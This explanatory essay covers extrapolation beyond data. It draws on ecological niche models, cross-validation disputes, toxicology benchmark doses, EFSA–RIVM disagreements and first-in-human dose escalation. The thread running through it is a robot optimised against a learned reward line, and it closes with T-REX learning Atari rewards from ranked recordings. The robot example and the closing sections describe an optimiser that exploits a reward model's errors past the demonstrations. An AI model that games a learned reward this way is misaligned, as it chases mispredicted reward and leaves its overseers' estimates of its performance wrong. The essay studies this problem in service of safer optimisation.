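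Models of animal counts usually predict the logarithm of the expected number, so the ecologist has to convert the variance back to animals. A common approximation multiplies the standard deviation on the log scale by the expected count. If that standard deviation is 0.3 at two places where the model predicts 10 and 100 animals, the standard deviations in animals are 3 and 30, and the variances are 9 and 900. The higher variance makes the second place much more likely to fall outside the hull. Conn and colleagues acknowledge that for counts the hull will tend to detect only predictions that are too high. That would be useful against an optimiser, which looks for high predictions, but it comes from the logarithm, so a model that predicts reward directly, like the robot's line, doesn't have this property.

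When a model predicts several quantities at once, its uncertainty is a matrix of variances and covariances. Bartley and colleagues modelled phosphorus, nitrogen, algae and water clarity together for over 7,000 American lakes. They reduced the matrix to a single number, either by adding up the variances or by taking the determinant, which also reflects how the errors are correlated. They then compared that number with its values at the sampled lakes.

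### How far is the nearest record?

A point can be close to the centre of the data but have no records near it, for example when the data form a ring or two separate clusters. Several measures therefore use the distance to the nearest records instead of the distance to the centre.

*Constraints on interpretation of ecological niche models by limited environmental ranges* (2013) introduced mobility-oriented parity, or MOP. It averages the distance from a new point to the nearest part of the training data, such as the closest 10%, and converts the result to a similarity score between 0 and 1. Any point with a variable out of range gets 0, so MOP can't distinguish speed 5 from speed 10 when both are out of range. The scale also depends on the set of points to predict, so adding one very remote point can raise the others' similarity scores.

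Shape, a measure from 2023, takes the Mahalanobis distance from a new point to the nearest training point, divides it by the training points' average distance from their centre, and expresses the result as a percentage. The robot's demonstrations are on average 1.2 from their central speed of 2. Speed 5 is 1 from the nearest demonstration, so its Shape value is 1/1.2, or 83%. Speed 6 has a value of 167%. Shape has no default cut-off.

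*Predicting into Unknown Space?* (Meyer and Pebesma, 2020) proposes a similar measure with a rule for choosing the cut-off. Each variable is divided by its standard deviation and multiplied by its importance in the fitted model. One way to measure importance is to shuffle the variable's values and see how much the model's error grows. The dissimilarity index is then the distance from a new point to the nearest training point, divided by the average distance between pairs of training points. The average distance between two robot demonstrations, over all ten pairs, is 2, so the index is 0.5 at speed 5, 1 at speed 6 and 3 at speed 10.

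The cut-off comes from cross-validation, a standard way to estimate a model's error without new data. The analyst divides the data into parts called folds, fits the model to all but one, measures its error on the remaining fold, and repeats this for each fold. Meyer and Pebesma calculate the dissimilarity index of every training point relative to the other folds, and set the cut-off at the 95th percentile of these values. Points at or below the cut-off form the area of applicability, where the cross-validation error should apply on average. They took the idea from chemistry, where researchers call it the domain of applicability.

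If each robot demonstration is its own fold, the nearest other demonstration is always 1 away, so every demonstration has an index of 0.5, and the cut-off is also 0.5. Speed 5, the true optimum, is just inside the area of applicability, although it is outside Cook's hull. Speed 6 is outside the area of applicability.

The table compares the measures. The first two columns use the five demonstrations of speed alone, and the last two use the six demonstrations of speed and load, with equal weights in the dissimilarity index.

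| Measure and limit | Speed 5 | Speed 6 | Speed 4, load 4 | Speed 5, load 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MESS, at least 0 | −25, out | −50, out | 67, in | 33, in |
| ExDet | out (range) | out (range) | out (combination) | out (combination) |
| Generalised hull, leverage at most 0.6 | 1.1, out | 1.8, out | 1.17, out | 4.17, out |
| Shape, at most 100% (chosen for illustration) | 83%, in | 167%, out | 92%, in | 263%, out |
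| Dissimilarity index, at most 0.5 (speed) or 0.87 (speed and load) | 0.5, in | 1, out | 0.39, in | 0.87, in |

The dissimilarity index works well for speed alone, but it accepts a heavy load at high speed, which falls exactly at its cut-off. The index uses ordinary distance, which doesn't account for the robot's speed tending to fall as its load rose. The cut-off is also high because the demonstrations are sparse.

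Cross-validation with larger folds loosens the cut-off further. Suppose the engineers put speeds 0 and 1 in one fold, 2 in another, and 3 and 4 in a third. The cut-off rises to 1, which admits speed 6. The cross-validation root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) also rises, from 3.5 to 5.8, because each test is harder. The line's actual error is 3.2 over the whole-number speeds from 0 to 5 and 6.1 over those from 0 to 6, so in both cases the cross-validation error is close to the actual average error in the area, as the definition requires.

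But the optimiser would choose the fastest speed each cut-off allows. The error there is 7 with the first cut-off and 14 with the second, at least twice the cross-validation error in each case. The robot does fine at both speeds, but the engineers' estimate of its reward would be inaccurate.

### Do the cut-offs catch bad predictions?

Simulated species are useful for testing these measures because the ecologist knows their true distribution. Conn and colleagues generated 100 landscapes of 900 cells each, in which animal numbers depended on three habitat variables. They gave their models counts from 45 cells and only two of the three variables. One survey sampled cells spread evenly over the landscape, and a second, more convenient survey favoured cells near a base in the middle.

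In the paper's illustrative convenience survey, the model overestimated the total population by 57%. Within the generalised hull, it overestimated by 16%. Over all 100 landscapes, two of the three kinds of model overestimated by about 30% on average with convenience surveys. Restricting their predictions to the hull brought the average error to slightly below zero. The median error was near zero even without the restriction, so the high average came from a minority of very large overestimates, which are the errors an optimiser would find.

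The researchers then applied the hull to ribbon seals in the Bering Sea, using counts from aerial photographs. Two of the three models predicted implausibly many seals along the southern edge of the study area, mostly outside the hull. Much of that edge was open water, and the survey was counting seals on ice. Discarding those predictions would have left no estimate for part of the sea, so the researchers added artificial counts of zero wherever there was almost no ice. After this correction, the three models' estimates for the whole area ranged from about 64,000 to 92,000 seals. For the cells inside all three models' hulls, they ranged from 53,000 to 59,000, so most of the remaining disagreement came from extrapolation. These estimates leave out seals that the cameras missed.

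The same remedy would help the engineers only if their model can fit a curve, such as a quadratic. If they were sure that the robot would break everything at full speed, they could add a reward of 0 at speed 10. With a straight-line model, this would tilt the fitted line slightly downwards, and the optimiser would choose speed 0.

A larger comparison used 760 simulated species and six modelling methods. The ecologists set predicted suitability to zero wherever a measure found too much extrapolation, then compared the resulting maps with the true suitability worldwide. The average error, on a suitability scale of 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.12. MESS, MOP, ExDet and environmental overlap all improved the maps by similar amounts. Shape did as well or better with the right cut-off, which was low for species with narrow niches and high for those with broad ones. An ecologist with a truncated sample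 may not know which kind the species is. Zero is also a good guess for species because most of the world is unsuitable for any one of them, but for the robot at speed 5 it would be wrong by 25.

Meyer and Pebesma tested their index on 972 simulated cases, which combined 81 patterns of suitability across Europe with four sample sizes and three random samples of each size. When they set the cut-off at the 95th percentile, the cross-validation error and the true error inside the area of applicability differed by only 0.002 on average. The true error was considerably higher outside the area. In one case they examine in detail, the cross-validation error was 0.08, and the true error was 0.07 inside the area and 0.38 outside it.

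The close match is weaker evidence than it looks, because Meyer and Pebesma chose the 95th percentile to produce it in these same simulations, which all had a similar design. The simulated suitability was also a clear function of the climate variables, so gaps in the data caused most of the errors. Meyer and Pebesma expect the index to track errors less closely when the variables explain less. The index also makes everything near a single isolated record look covered. Its importance weights come from the data, so a variable that made little difference there gets little weight, even if it matters a great deal outside the data.

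A random forest averages the predictions of hundreds of decision trees, and analysts often treat disagreement among the trees as a measure of uncertainty. Meyer and Pebesma show that the resulting intervals have constant width outside the range of the data. This happens because each tree divides the inputs into boxes and predicts one value in each. Past the last record, every tree has reached its outermost box, so the trees disagree as much just above speed 4 as at speed 10. In the detailed case, disagreement among the trees followed a very different pattern from the true errors, whereas the dissimilarity index had a correlation of 0.71 with those errors.

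### What happens when models move to new regions?

Real species provide a harder test, because the relationship may change from place to place. Charney and colleagues used records of 108 tree species from over 286,000 forest plots in the western United States. For each species, they divided the map into quarters at the median latitude and longitude of its records. They trained 11 algorithms on each quarter and tested them on the opposite one. Their main score was the probability that a model ranks a random plot with the species above a random plot without it, so guessing scores 0.5.

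Within the quarter used for training, every algorithm averaged above 0.7 on plots it hadn't seen. In the opposite quarter, many of the models did worse than guessing. The share that beat guessing ranged from 79% for generalised linear models, a standard form of regression, to 46% for a method that draws a box around the recorded conditions. Combining all the algorithms didn't solve the problem, since only 69% of the combined models beat guessing. Most algorithms overpredicted, placing species with small ranges in most of the plots. Charney and colleagues warn that, for about one species in three, a manager who used such a model to draw reserve boundaries could do worse than by choosing areas at random.

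They also list reasons the test may be too harsh. The models used only climate variables and the software's default settings, and dividing the map at the median is likely to truncate each species' niche. The median score in new regions was still near 0.7 for most algorithms, so the models were informative on average. But accuracy fell on both of the researchers' scores as the climate became less like the training climate. As geographical distance increased, it fell significantly on only one. Qiao (2018) found a similar decline with 11 algorithms and six regions of Eurasia. None of the algorithms accurately estimated the species' niche from one region's data.

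Models of bird abundance show the same weakness. Ecologists modelled the abundance of 129 North American bird species in hexagonal regions about 350 km across, and tested each region's model on the others. For the 109 species whose models worked reasonably well in their own regions, the correlation between predicted and observed abundance was 43% lower in other regions. Models tended to transfer worst for species with large ranges and short lives. In a further analysis of 96 species, differences in climate or vegetation were among the best explanations for the loss of accuracy in 54% of species, and geographic distance was among them in 28%.

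Distance may matter because birds of the same species face different competitors in different places, or belong to populations with different habits. Neither MESS nor the dissimilarity index can detect this, since they only measure whether conditions resemble those in the training data. A truncated niche can also make the birds' preferences appear to differ between regions when they are the same. If abundance peaks at a moderate temperature, it rises with temperature in a cold region and falls in a hot one.

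### A fair test without new data

The area of applicability is only as reliable as the cross-validation used to calculate it, and ecologists disagree about how to cross-validate. The usual method assigns records to folds at random. But field records tend to be clustered, and nearby places tend to be alike. A random test point therefore usually has a close neighbour in the training data, even if much of the map has none.

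The choice between random and spatially separated cross-validation folds can change how a model is judged. *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling* (Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer, 2026) cites a study by Ploton and colleagues in which a model of forest biomass in central Africa had an R² of 0.53 with random folds, but only 0.14 with folds separated in space. For a global map of nematodes, which are tiny soil worms, the corresponding figures were 0.46 and 0.19.

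Many ecologists concluded that test points should always be far from training points. Wadoux and colleagues objected in a 2021 paper, *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*. They argued that separating the folds overestimates the error, because it forces the model to extrapolate during the test even if it will mostly interpolate when someone uses the map. They would rather measure new places chosen at random from the whole map, and suggest random folds as a possible fallback. Their simulations support the objection where the records are spread evenly, but also show that random folds make a model look considerably better than it is when the records are clustered.

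Meyer and Pebesma simulated 500 records in 50 clusters. The estimated error was 0.021 with random folds and 0.039 when whole clusters were left out. They then worked out the area of applicability for each test. The true error was 0.024 in the area for random folds, which was much smaller and close to the clusters, and 0.043 in the larger area for leaving out clusters. Each estimate was roughly correct for its own area, but applying the lower one to the whole map would be a mistake.

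In May 2026, Linnenbrink and colleagues proposed prediction-domain adaptive evaluation, which chooses the folds to match the task. The analyst finds the distance from every place on the map to its nearest record, then divides the records so that the distances between test points and training points have a similar distribution. The folds resemble random ones if the records cover the map evenly and are farther apart if the records are clustered.

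They tested this on simulated maps of forest biomass in the Amazon, with four sampling patterns and 100 repetitions. The matched folds gave reliable error estimates for random, uneven and clustered records. When all the records came from one region and the model predicted another, every form of cross-validation underestimated the error. The estimates were closer to the true error when the researchers restricted predictions to the area of applicability, a method Meyer had helped develop.

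The robot's demonstrations show why matching fails far from the data. An engineer could mimic a prediction at speed 5, one step past the fastest demonstration, by fitting a line to speeds 0 to 3 and testing it at speed 4. Mimicking a prediction at speed 6 would leave only speeds 0 to 2 for fitting the line.

| Steps past the data | Speeds used to fit the test line | Overestimate at speed 4 (test) | Overestimate of the full line (actual) |
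|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 3 | 5 | 7, at speed 5 |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 8.3 | 14, at speed 6 |
| 3 | 0 and 1 | 12 | 23, at speed 7 |

All three tests would have shown the engineers that their line predicts too much reward at higher speeds. Leaving out the fastest demonstrations is therefore much more informative than leaving out random ones. But each test underestimates the actual error, because a line fitted to a longer stretch of this curve departs from it faster. No such test can extrapolate as far as the optimiser does, because the optimiser picks speed 10, which is six steps past the data, and the demonstrations span only four steps.

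## How does toxicology handle doses that were never tested?

The robot's engineers want to know what happens at speeds above any they tried. Toxicologists usually have to extrapolate downwards. They give animals large doses of a chemical, then judge how traces of it affect people who eat them for years. For decades they did this by extending the fitted curve down to those traces. European food regulators stopped doing so in 2005 and now use the curve mainly within the range of the data. First trials of new drugs in people move from lower doses to higher ones, as the engineers do with the robot's speed, and follow separate rules.

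### Two curves that fit the same animals

A dose-response curve shows how an effect changes with the dose. For a cancer-causing chemical, the effect is usually the share of animals that develop tumours. Some animals develop them without any exposure, so toxicologists work with the extra risk. If P(d) is the share affected at dose d, the extra risk is

(P(d) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0))

If 20% of untreated animals and 28% of animals given some dose get tumours, the extra risk is 10%, because the chemical caused tumours in 8 of every 80 animals that would otherwise have had none.

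Small risks are nearly impossible to observe. A common regulatory target is one extra cancer per million people over a lifetime. At that risk, an experiment with a million animals would produce about one extra cancer, which nobody could distinguish from the tumours that occur anyway. Laboratories therefore test small groups of animals at doses high enough to affect a noticeable share of them.

Suppose the extra tumour risk at dose d is either 0.01d, a straight line, or 0.001d², a curve. Both give a risk of 10% at dose 10. In a group of 50 animals at dose 5, with no background tumours, the line predicts 2.5 cases and the curve 1.25. The chance of exactly two cases is 26% under the line and 23% under the curve, so that result would hardly favour either. Yet at dose 0.1 the line predicts one case per 1,000 animals and the curve one per 100,000.

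The disagreement grows as the target risk shrinks:

| Extra risk | Dose, by the line | Dose, by the curve | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 1% | 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 0.0001 | 0.032 | 316 |

This is the model dependence that King and Zeng describe, and in toxicology the choice of model can determine whether a food stays on sale.

### One dataset, four safe doses

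Real data produce gaps just as large. *Critical Evaluation of Evidence Concerning the Empirical Form of Dose-Response Relationships* (Idahosa-Taylor, 2012), a review for the UK's Food Standards Agency, describes an experiment in which Bailey and colleagues fed 40,800 rainbow trout the carcinogen dibenzo[a,l]pyrene at doses from zero to 225 parts per million (ppm). They chose trout because the fish are cheap to keep and only about one in 1,000 gets liver cancer without exposure. The lowest dose above zero was 0.45 ppm, or 450 parts per billion (ppb).

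The researchers tried nine models, and three fitted well. They compared those three with the default method of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which takes a cautious estimate of the dose that causes 10% extra risk and draws a straight line from there to zero. Each method gives a "virtually safe dose", where the predicted risk is one in a million.

| Method | Safe dose for liver cancer (ppb) | Safe dose for stomach cancer (ppb) |
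|---|---|---|
| EPA's straight line | 0.126 | 0.326 |
| Ryzin–Rai model | 66 | 460 |
| Logit-type model | 158 | 120 |
| Linear probit model | 186 | 1,813 |

For liver cancer, the straight line gives a safe dose about 500 to 1,500 times lower than the fitted models do. Even the three models that fit well give safe doses that differ by a factor of 3 for the liver and 15 for the stomach, where the data at low doses were more scattered.

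The trout data are evidence against the straight line. On a graph with logarithmic scales, a response proportional to dose has a slope of 1. The Ryzin–Rai model's slope for liver tumours was 2.28, with a standard error of 0.36. But all the estimated safe doses for the liver are below the lowest dose any fish ate, so they still depend on the curve keeping its shape at untested doses.

Bailey and colleagues also tried a more easily measured substitute for tumours, the number of places where the carcinogen had bound to the fish's DNA. This damage was on the causal path to cancer, but its curve had a different shape from the tumours', with a slope of only 1.31. Using that shape instead would have put the safe dose at 2.5 ppb, which is 20 times the default but far below what the tumour models gave.

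The trout's curve also does not apply to other animals. In an experiment with 4,080 rats and two related carcinogens, liver tumours rose roughly in proportion to dose below 1 ppm, but tumours of the oesophagus did not. The researchers thought the proportional pattern would probably continue at lower doses, but could not test this.

### What could 24,000 mice settle?

The largest of these rodent experiments was the ED01 study, for which the US National Center for Toxicological Research used 24,192 female mice. ED01 stands for the effective dose that causes tumours in 1% of animals above the background rate. Ordinary experiments at the time could detect an increase of about 4 to 6%. The mice ate food containing either 30 to 150 ppm of 2-acetylaminofluorene, which causes liver and bladder cancer, or none.

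The study measured small effects more precisely and showed that the two organs respond differently. Bladder tumours were rare at the lower doses, but their incidence rose steeply at the higher ones. The centre reported a nearly linear response over the tested range and dismissed the idea of a threshold, a dose below which the chemical causes no cancer. A task force of the Society of Toxicology reanalysed the data, considering when tumours appeared as well as how many there were. It concluded that the chemical had no effect on bladder tumours below 60 ppm. The centre rejected this conclusion and criticised the task force's model.

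Purchase and Auton later showed that the results were weak evidence about the bladder at low doses. To confirm an increase as small as the one observed at 30 ppm, the researchers would have needed about 27,000 mice in that group alone, more than in the whole experiment. When Purchase and Auton plotted the results with only the dose on a logarithmic scale, a threshold seemed obvious. It seemed much less obvious when they put the tumour rate on a logarithmic scale too.

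Waddell used a logarithmic dose scale to argue for thresholds in both organs. His critics, as Idahosa-Taylor recounts, objected that the method left out the control group, since a logarithmic scale has no zero, and that drawing a line through two doses forces a threshold to appear. The example above supports them. If the true extra risk is 0.01d, it is 10% at dose 10 and 5% at dose 5. On a logarithmic dose scale, a straight line through those two points drops by 5 percentage points each time the dose halves, so it reaches zero at dose 2.5, where the true extra risk is 2.5%.

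The lowest dose in ED01 was a fifth of the highest. The experiment could therefore describe the response in that range very well, but any conclusion about whether a threshold existed below it depended on which model the analyst preferred.

### Stopping where the data stop

In 2005 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) decided against extrapolating to low doses for carcinogens that damage DNA. Its scientists had serious reservations because mathematical models gave answers that differed by orders of magnitude, according to Schlatter (2023) in *EFSA's use of the BMD approach*. They recommended the benchmark-dose method instead.

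The analyst first picks a small response that experiments can still measure, called the benchmark response. For tumours this is usually an extra risk of 10%. *Benchmark Dose Modelling in a UK Chemical Risk Assessment Framework*, from Britain's Committee on Toxicity (COT), notes that the US EPA suggests the same figure for comparing chemicals, because most cancer experiments can't detect a much smaller response. The benchmark dose (BMD) is the dose at which the curve fitted to the data reaches that response. The analyst then calculates an interval for the BMD and uses its lower end, the BMDL.

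Hardy, Benford and colleagues (2017), in *Use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*, give an example with a continuous measurement and a benchmark response of 5%. The fitted curve starts at 8.7 in unexposed animals, so a 5% increase brings it to about 9.14. The curve reaches that level at a dose of 21.5, which is the benchmark dose (BMD). The lower confidence limit on that dose (BMDL) is 18.

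The next step doesn't use a curve. For many chemicals, regulators divide the BMDL by uncertainty factors, typically 10 for differences between animals and people and another 10 for differences among people. A BMDL of 18 would become a limit of 0.18. For carcinogens that damage DNA, EFSA divides the BMDL by the amount people consume to get the margin of exposure. A margin above 10,000 usually indicates low concern. If the risk fell in a straight line from 10% at the BMDL, a margin of 10,000 would mean a risk of one in 100,000. If it fell with the square of the dose, the risk would be one in a billion. Regulators can calculate the margin without assuming either relationship, but they can't then use it to estimate how many cancers the exposure would cause.

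The method replaces an older one based on the no-observed-adverse-effect level (NOAEL), the highest tested dose with no detectable harm. A dose that harms 10% of animals will harm none in a group of 20 about 12% of the time, so a small study can miss the harm and report a NOAEL that is too high. With the BMDL, by contrast, sparse data widen the interval and lower its bottom end, so a poor experiment leads to a stricter limit.

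But poor data can still make the BMDL depend on the model. EFSA and the international food-additives committee JECFA analysed the same experiment, in which rats consumed 3-MCPD, a contaminant of processed food. For abnormal cell growth in the males' kidneys, EFSA calculated a BMDL of 0.077 mg per kilogram of body weight per day, and JECFA 0.87. Schlatter attributes the difference to JECFA's constraint on how steeply the curve could rise near zero dose, which EFSA didn't apply.

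### How EFSA averages its models

To address this, EFSA's current guidance recommends Bayesian model averaging, which combines estimates from many models (More, Bampidis and colleagues, 2022, *Guidance on the use of the benchmark dose approach in risk assessment*). For a measurement such as body weight, the standard set has 16 models, one for each pairing of eight curve shapes with two assumptions about how individual animals vary. The analyst gives each model's parameters a prior, a probability distribution that describes which values are plausible before the experiment. The data then update these distributions and determine how much weight each model gets. Mixing the models' estimates by weight produces one probability distribution for the BMD. Its 5th percentile is the BMDL and its 95th is the upper bound, or BMDU.

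Averaging works well if at least one candidate fits well, and More and colleagues recommend checking this. However, each candidate curve only rises or only falls, so none could represent the peak in the robot's reward. Even including the right curve might not be enough. Suppose noisy measurements left the engineers unable to choose between the line 2 + 6x and the true curve 10x − x², and they averaged the two equally. The average peaks at speed 8, where it predicts a reward of 33. The robot would earn 16 there, less than in its best demonstration.

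The guidance advises looking for an alternative to the BMDL if any of these apply:

- no candidate model fits well enough;
- the BMD is more than 20 times the BMDL;
- the BMDU is more than 50 times the BMDL;
- the BMD is 10 times lower than the lowest dose tested above zero.

The last rule directly limits extrapolation. EFSA adapted the cut-offs from default rules that the US EPA proposed for judging single models. More and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-offs have no basis in statistical theory, that nobody has tested them empirically, and that their suitability for averaged models needs further study. They therefore call for expert judgement when a cut-off is breached.

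The kidney data show that an estimate can pass these ratio checks and still differ widely from another agency's. For the male rats, EFSA got an interval from 0.20 to 1.95 with the averaging method it used in 2017. The upper bound is about 10 times the lower, well below the ratio of 50, yet JECFA's averaged BMDL was 0.89, more than four times EFSA's 0.20.

### The Dutch objection

RIVM, the Dutch public health institute whose software EFSA had used before, disagreed with the new guidance strongly enough to start a formal procedure under EU food law. EFSA (2023) recorded the arguments in the minutes of a meeting that December.

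RIVM holds that ratios between doses are what matter in toxicology, so going from 1 to 2 mg is equivalent to going from 10 to 20 mg. It wants every model to treat doses and responses this way, and objects to averaging such models with others that don't. In an analysis of four chemicals, it also found that changing a measurement from centimetres to millimetres could alter one model's BMD by up to a factor of 50, although the average over all the models stayed the same. EFSA replied that nobody knows the true distribution in advance and that a more varied set of models is more likely to include a good one.

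A second dispute concerns the curve's steepness near zero, which had also divided EFSA and JECFA. In a third curve for the earlier example, extra risk grows with the square root of the dose and again reaches 10% at dose 10. At dose 5, this curve predicts 3.5 cases among 50 animals, compared with 2.5 for the line, but at dose 0.1 its risk is 1%, ten times the line's. Raising the dose to any power below 1 makes the curve infinitely steep at zero. RIVM's software allows such powers without restriction, while EFSA's prior gives them a probability of only 15%. RIVM complained that the guidance doesn't explain where this prior came from.

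In 1,000 simulated experiments cited by EFSA, the interval from RIVM's software missed the true BMD about 40% of the time, often with a lower bound close to zero, while EFSA's always contained it. This supports some restraint on steepness, at least for data like these. But a 90% interval should miss about one time in ten, so the absence of any misses suggests that EFSA's intervals were too wide or that the prior happened to fit the true values used in the simulations.

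RIVM also objected that the guidance allows a NOAEL as a last resort when the data can't support a BMDL, arguing that this merely hides how little the experiment showed. EFSA answered that it meant the option for extreme cases and that assessors should report the BMD's interval alongside the NOAEL. The meeting resolved none of these disagreements, and in June 2024 the two sides agreed on the wording of the minutes and closed the procedure with their differences on record.

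Aerts, Kremer and colleagues (2026) argue for EFSA's side in *A new bayesian framework for dose-response modelling and benchmark dose determination*. In simulations based on a study of bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, only 3% of estimates from the older method had a BMDU less than 50 times the BMDL, compared with 83% from the Bayesian method. Two of the four researchers work at EFSA, and a third, Aerts, served on its working group for the method.

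The ratio measures how narrow an interval is, not whether it contains the true BMD. An interval from 1 to 2 passes even if the true BMD is 10. When data are scarce, much of the narrowing comes from the prior. More and colleagues give an example in which every dose produced the maximum effect. With vague priors, the BMDU was over 70 times the BMDL. Priors based on a rough location for the BMD narrowed the interval but, according to the guidance, would bias the estimate if that location were wrong.

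### Going up: the first doses in people

When a new drug is first tested in people, its useful dose may be many times higher than a safe starting dose. Researchers start low, raise the dose in limited steps, and observe people at each level before going on, rather than relying only on a curve fitted to animal data to predict the effects of higher doses.

Cancer trials traditionally use the 3 + 3 design. Three patients receive the lowest dose. If none has a severe side effect, the next three get the next dose. If one does, three more patients get the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of them has a severe side effect. Escalation stops if two or more patients at the same dose have severe side effects. The percentage increases often shrink as the dose rises, from 100% to 67%, 50%, 40% and 33%, so a trial that starts at 1 unit continues with 2, 3.3, 5, 7 and 9.3.

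Such small groups give limited protection. A dose that causes severe side effects in half of all patients still has a 17% chance of passing. This is the 0.5³ chance that none of the first three patients reacts, plus the 3 × 0.5³ × 0.5³ chance that one reacts and none of the next three do. If a harmful dose passes, the small steps between doses limit how much worse the next one can be.

Newer designs fit a curve to the results from all patients so far and use it to choose the next dose. An early version, the continual reassessment method of 1990, gave each patient the dose whose predicted level of side effects was closest to the target. With only a few patients treated, the chosen dose could jump several steps at once, so later versions did not allow skipping untested doses.

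In 1998 the statisticians Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed a dosing method called escalation with overdose control. It calculates the probability that each dose exceeds the highest tolerable one, then picks the largest dose for which this probability is no more than a set limit, often 25%. Suppose the data imply a 25% chance that the highest tolerable dose is below 5 and a 50% chance that it is below 6. A method that used the median would give the next patient 6, while overdose control would give 5. If the last tested level was 3 and the next on the list is 4, a rule against skipping levels would lower the dose further, to 4.

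The probability still comes from a model, which can be badly wrong at a dose nobody has taken. The ban on skipping levels protects patients when the model is wrong, because it depends only on what the researchers have already observed. The robot's engineers could have found the peak the same way, since single steps from speed 4 would have shown rewards of 25 and then 24.

### The trial of TGN1412

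On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, at Northwick Park Hospital in London. TGN1412 is an antibody that activates T cells, which direct much of the immune response. Two men received a placebo, and six received the drug at 0.1 mg per kilogram, 1/500 of the dose that monkeys had tolerated without apparent harm. The researchers had planned three higher doses for later groups.

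The infusions started about ten minutes apart. By the time the first man's reaction became clear, all six had received the drug. Each suffered a massive release of inflammatory signals and multiple organ failure. All survived, though one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

The safety margin of 500 depended on monkeys and people responding to the drug in the same way. Later research found that the monkeys' equivalent T cells lacked the molecule that TGN1412 binds to, so even a large dose couldn't set off the reaction. The human dose was small by weight, but it was enough to occupy roughly 90% of the drug's targets in the body.

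An expert group set up by the British government and led by Gordon Duff recommended basing the first dose of such drugs on the smallest amount likely to have any biological effect in people, as estimated from tests on human cells as well as animals. It also recommended treating one person first and waiting long enough to see any reaction before treating the next. The European Medicines Agency adopted similar rules in 2007.

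How long researchers need to wait to see whether a dose is safe depends on how the harm develops. In a 2016 trial in Rennes, France, volunteers tolerated single doses of up to 100 mg of the drug BIA 10-2474, but one man died after taking 50 mg a day for several days. The European Medicines Agency revised its guideline on early clinical trials in 2017 to cover repeated doses and to make researchers set a maximum exposure in advance.

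### Where the comparison breaks down

Low-dose toxicology has measurements on both sides of the dose in question, from the control group at zero and the treated groups at higher doses. If harm only increases with dose, the extra risk anywhere below the true benchmark dose (BMD) must lie between 0 and the benchmark response, regardless of the curve's shape. The line and the curve in the first example differ a hundredfold at dose 0.1, but the absolute difference is less than 0.1 percentage points. Even a difference that small matters to a regulator, because millions of people may consume the chemical. For the robot, no measurement beyond the demonstrations limits how far the models can diverge.

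A regulator who is unsure can also set a lower limit, because less of a contaminant is safer. This can fail for nutrients. More and colleagues point out that too little of a nutrient is harmful as well as too much, and that a BMDL may fall below the amount people need to stay healthy. They say the method needs more use in nutrition before anyone can write guidance for it. The robot's speed is like a nutrient dose, since the robot earns no reward at either the lowest or the highest speed.

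An engineer who optimises a learned reward can use the starting policy as a rough control, because people can examine its behaviour. But optimisation moves the policy away from that control, and there is no second control beyond the range of the data. Drug trials that raise the dose have the same problem, and they manage it by measuring harm directly at every step along a single scale. A chatbot's policy can change in many ways at once. The KL divergence reduces these changes to one distance, so two policies equally far from the start may behave quite differently, and a good result for one doesn't establish that the other is safe.

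## Can a learned reward produce better behaviour than any demonstration?

Regulators limit extrapolation because a wrong prediction could poison people. In a video game, a wrong prediction only leads to a low score, so researchers can optimise a learned reward as hard as they like and then check the system's actual score. Several such experiments produced systems that outscored every demonstration they had learned from, sometimes many times over. However, most of the demonstrations were poor, and few of these systems played better than a good human player can.

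### Learning from ranked games

Trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation (T-REX) needs only recordings and their order from worst to best. Brown and colleagues tested it on eight Atari games, with 12 recordings of each. The players were versions of one AI system saved at intervals during its training, and the researchers ranked the recordings by their true scores.

The program picks two recordings at random, cuts a snippet of 50 to 100 frames from each, and labels the snippet from the higher-ranked recording as better. This label is sometimes wrong, since a weak player can briefly play well. The snippet from the better recording never starts earlier than the other one, which avoids the worst mistakes, such as comparing the opening of a good game with late progress in a bad one. This method turned 12 recordings into 6,000 labelled pairs for every game except Enduro, where short snippets didn't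 work.

A neural network then gives every frame a reward. It sees the screen with the score and the remaining lives blanked out. The rewards in each snippet add up to a total R, and the Bradley–Terry formula supplies the loss that training minimises for each pair:

loss = −log [ 1 / (1 + e^−(R_better − R_worse)) ]

The loss is 0.13 if the better snippet's total is 3 and the other's is 1, and 2.13 if the totals are swapped. Finally, reinforcement learning trains a new player for 50 million frames to maximise the learned reward, without access to the true score.

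| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX player | Learned reward past the demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | accurate |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | accurate |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | accurate |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | weak |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | weak |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | weak |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | accurate |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | accurate |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball to break bricks, suggests why. The learned reward depends mainly on which bricks remain, and each further brick broken also raises the true score, so a reward that continues the demonstrated trend stays roughly right. On the robot's speed dial, by contrast, the trend reverses just past the demonstrated range.

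The T-REX player scored 0 in Hero, a maze game in which the player has to blow up walls, rescue people and destroy enemies. Brown and colleagues suspect that T-REX struggles to balance several objectives. Results were similarly mixed when T-REX learned from recordings of novice human players. It beat the best novice in Q\*bert (6,869 against 875), Space Invaders (1,092 against 470) and Video Pinball (20,000 against 4,210). But it scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, another maze game, where the best novice scored 2,600, and its score of 551 in Ms Pacman was below even the novices' average of 818.

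The ranking can contain many errors. When paid online workers compared videos of the original Atari recordings, the majority choice matched the true scores in 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games, but it scored almost nothing in Enduro, where agreement was lowest.

Brown and colleagues also used T-REX to make simulated robots travel as far as possible. With the weakest demonstrations, a hopping robot improved from 3.7 to 15.1 units of distance, close to the 15.9 it reached when trained the same way on the true reward. A running robot called HalfCheetah improved from 12.5 to 46.9, but reached 199 when trained on the true reward. Its demonstrations showed it crawling, and T-REX produced a faster crawl. A four-legged robot, Ant, travelled only 7.3 units after learning from demonstrations that reached 54.6.

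### Does the learned reward stay accurate past the data?

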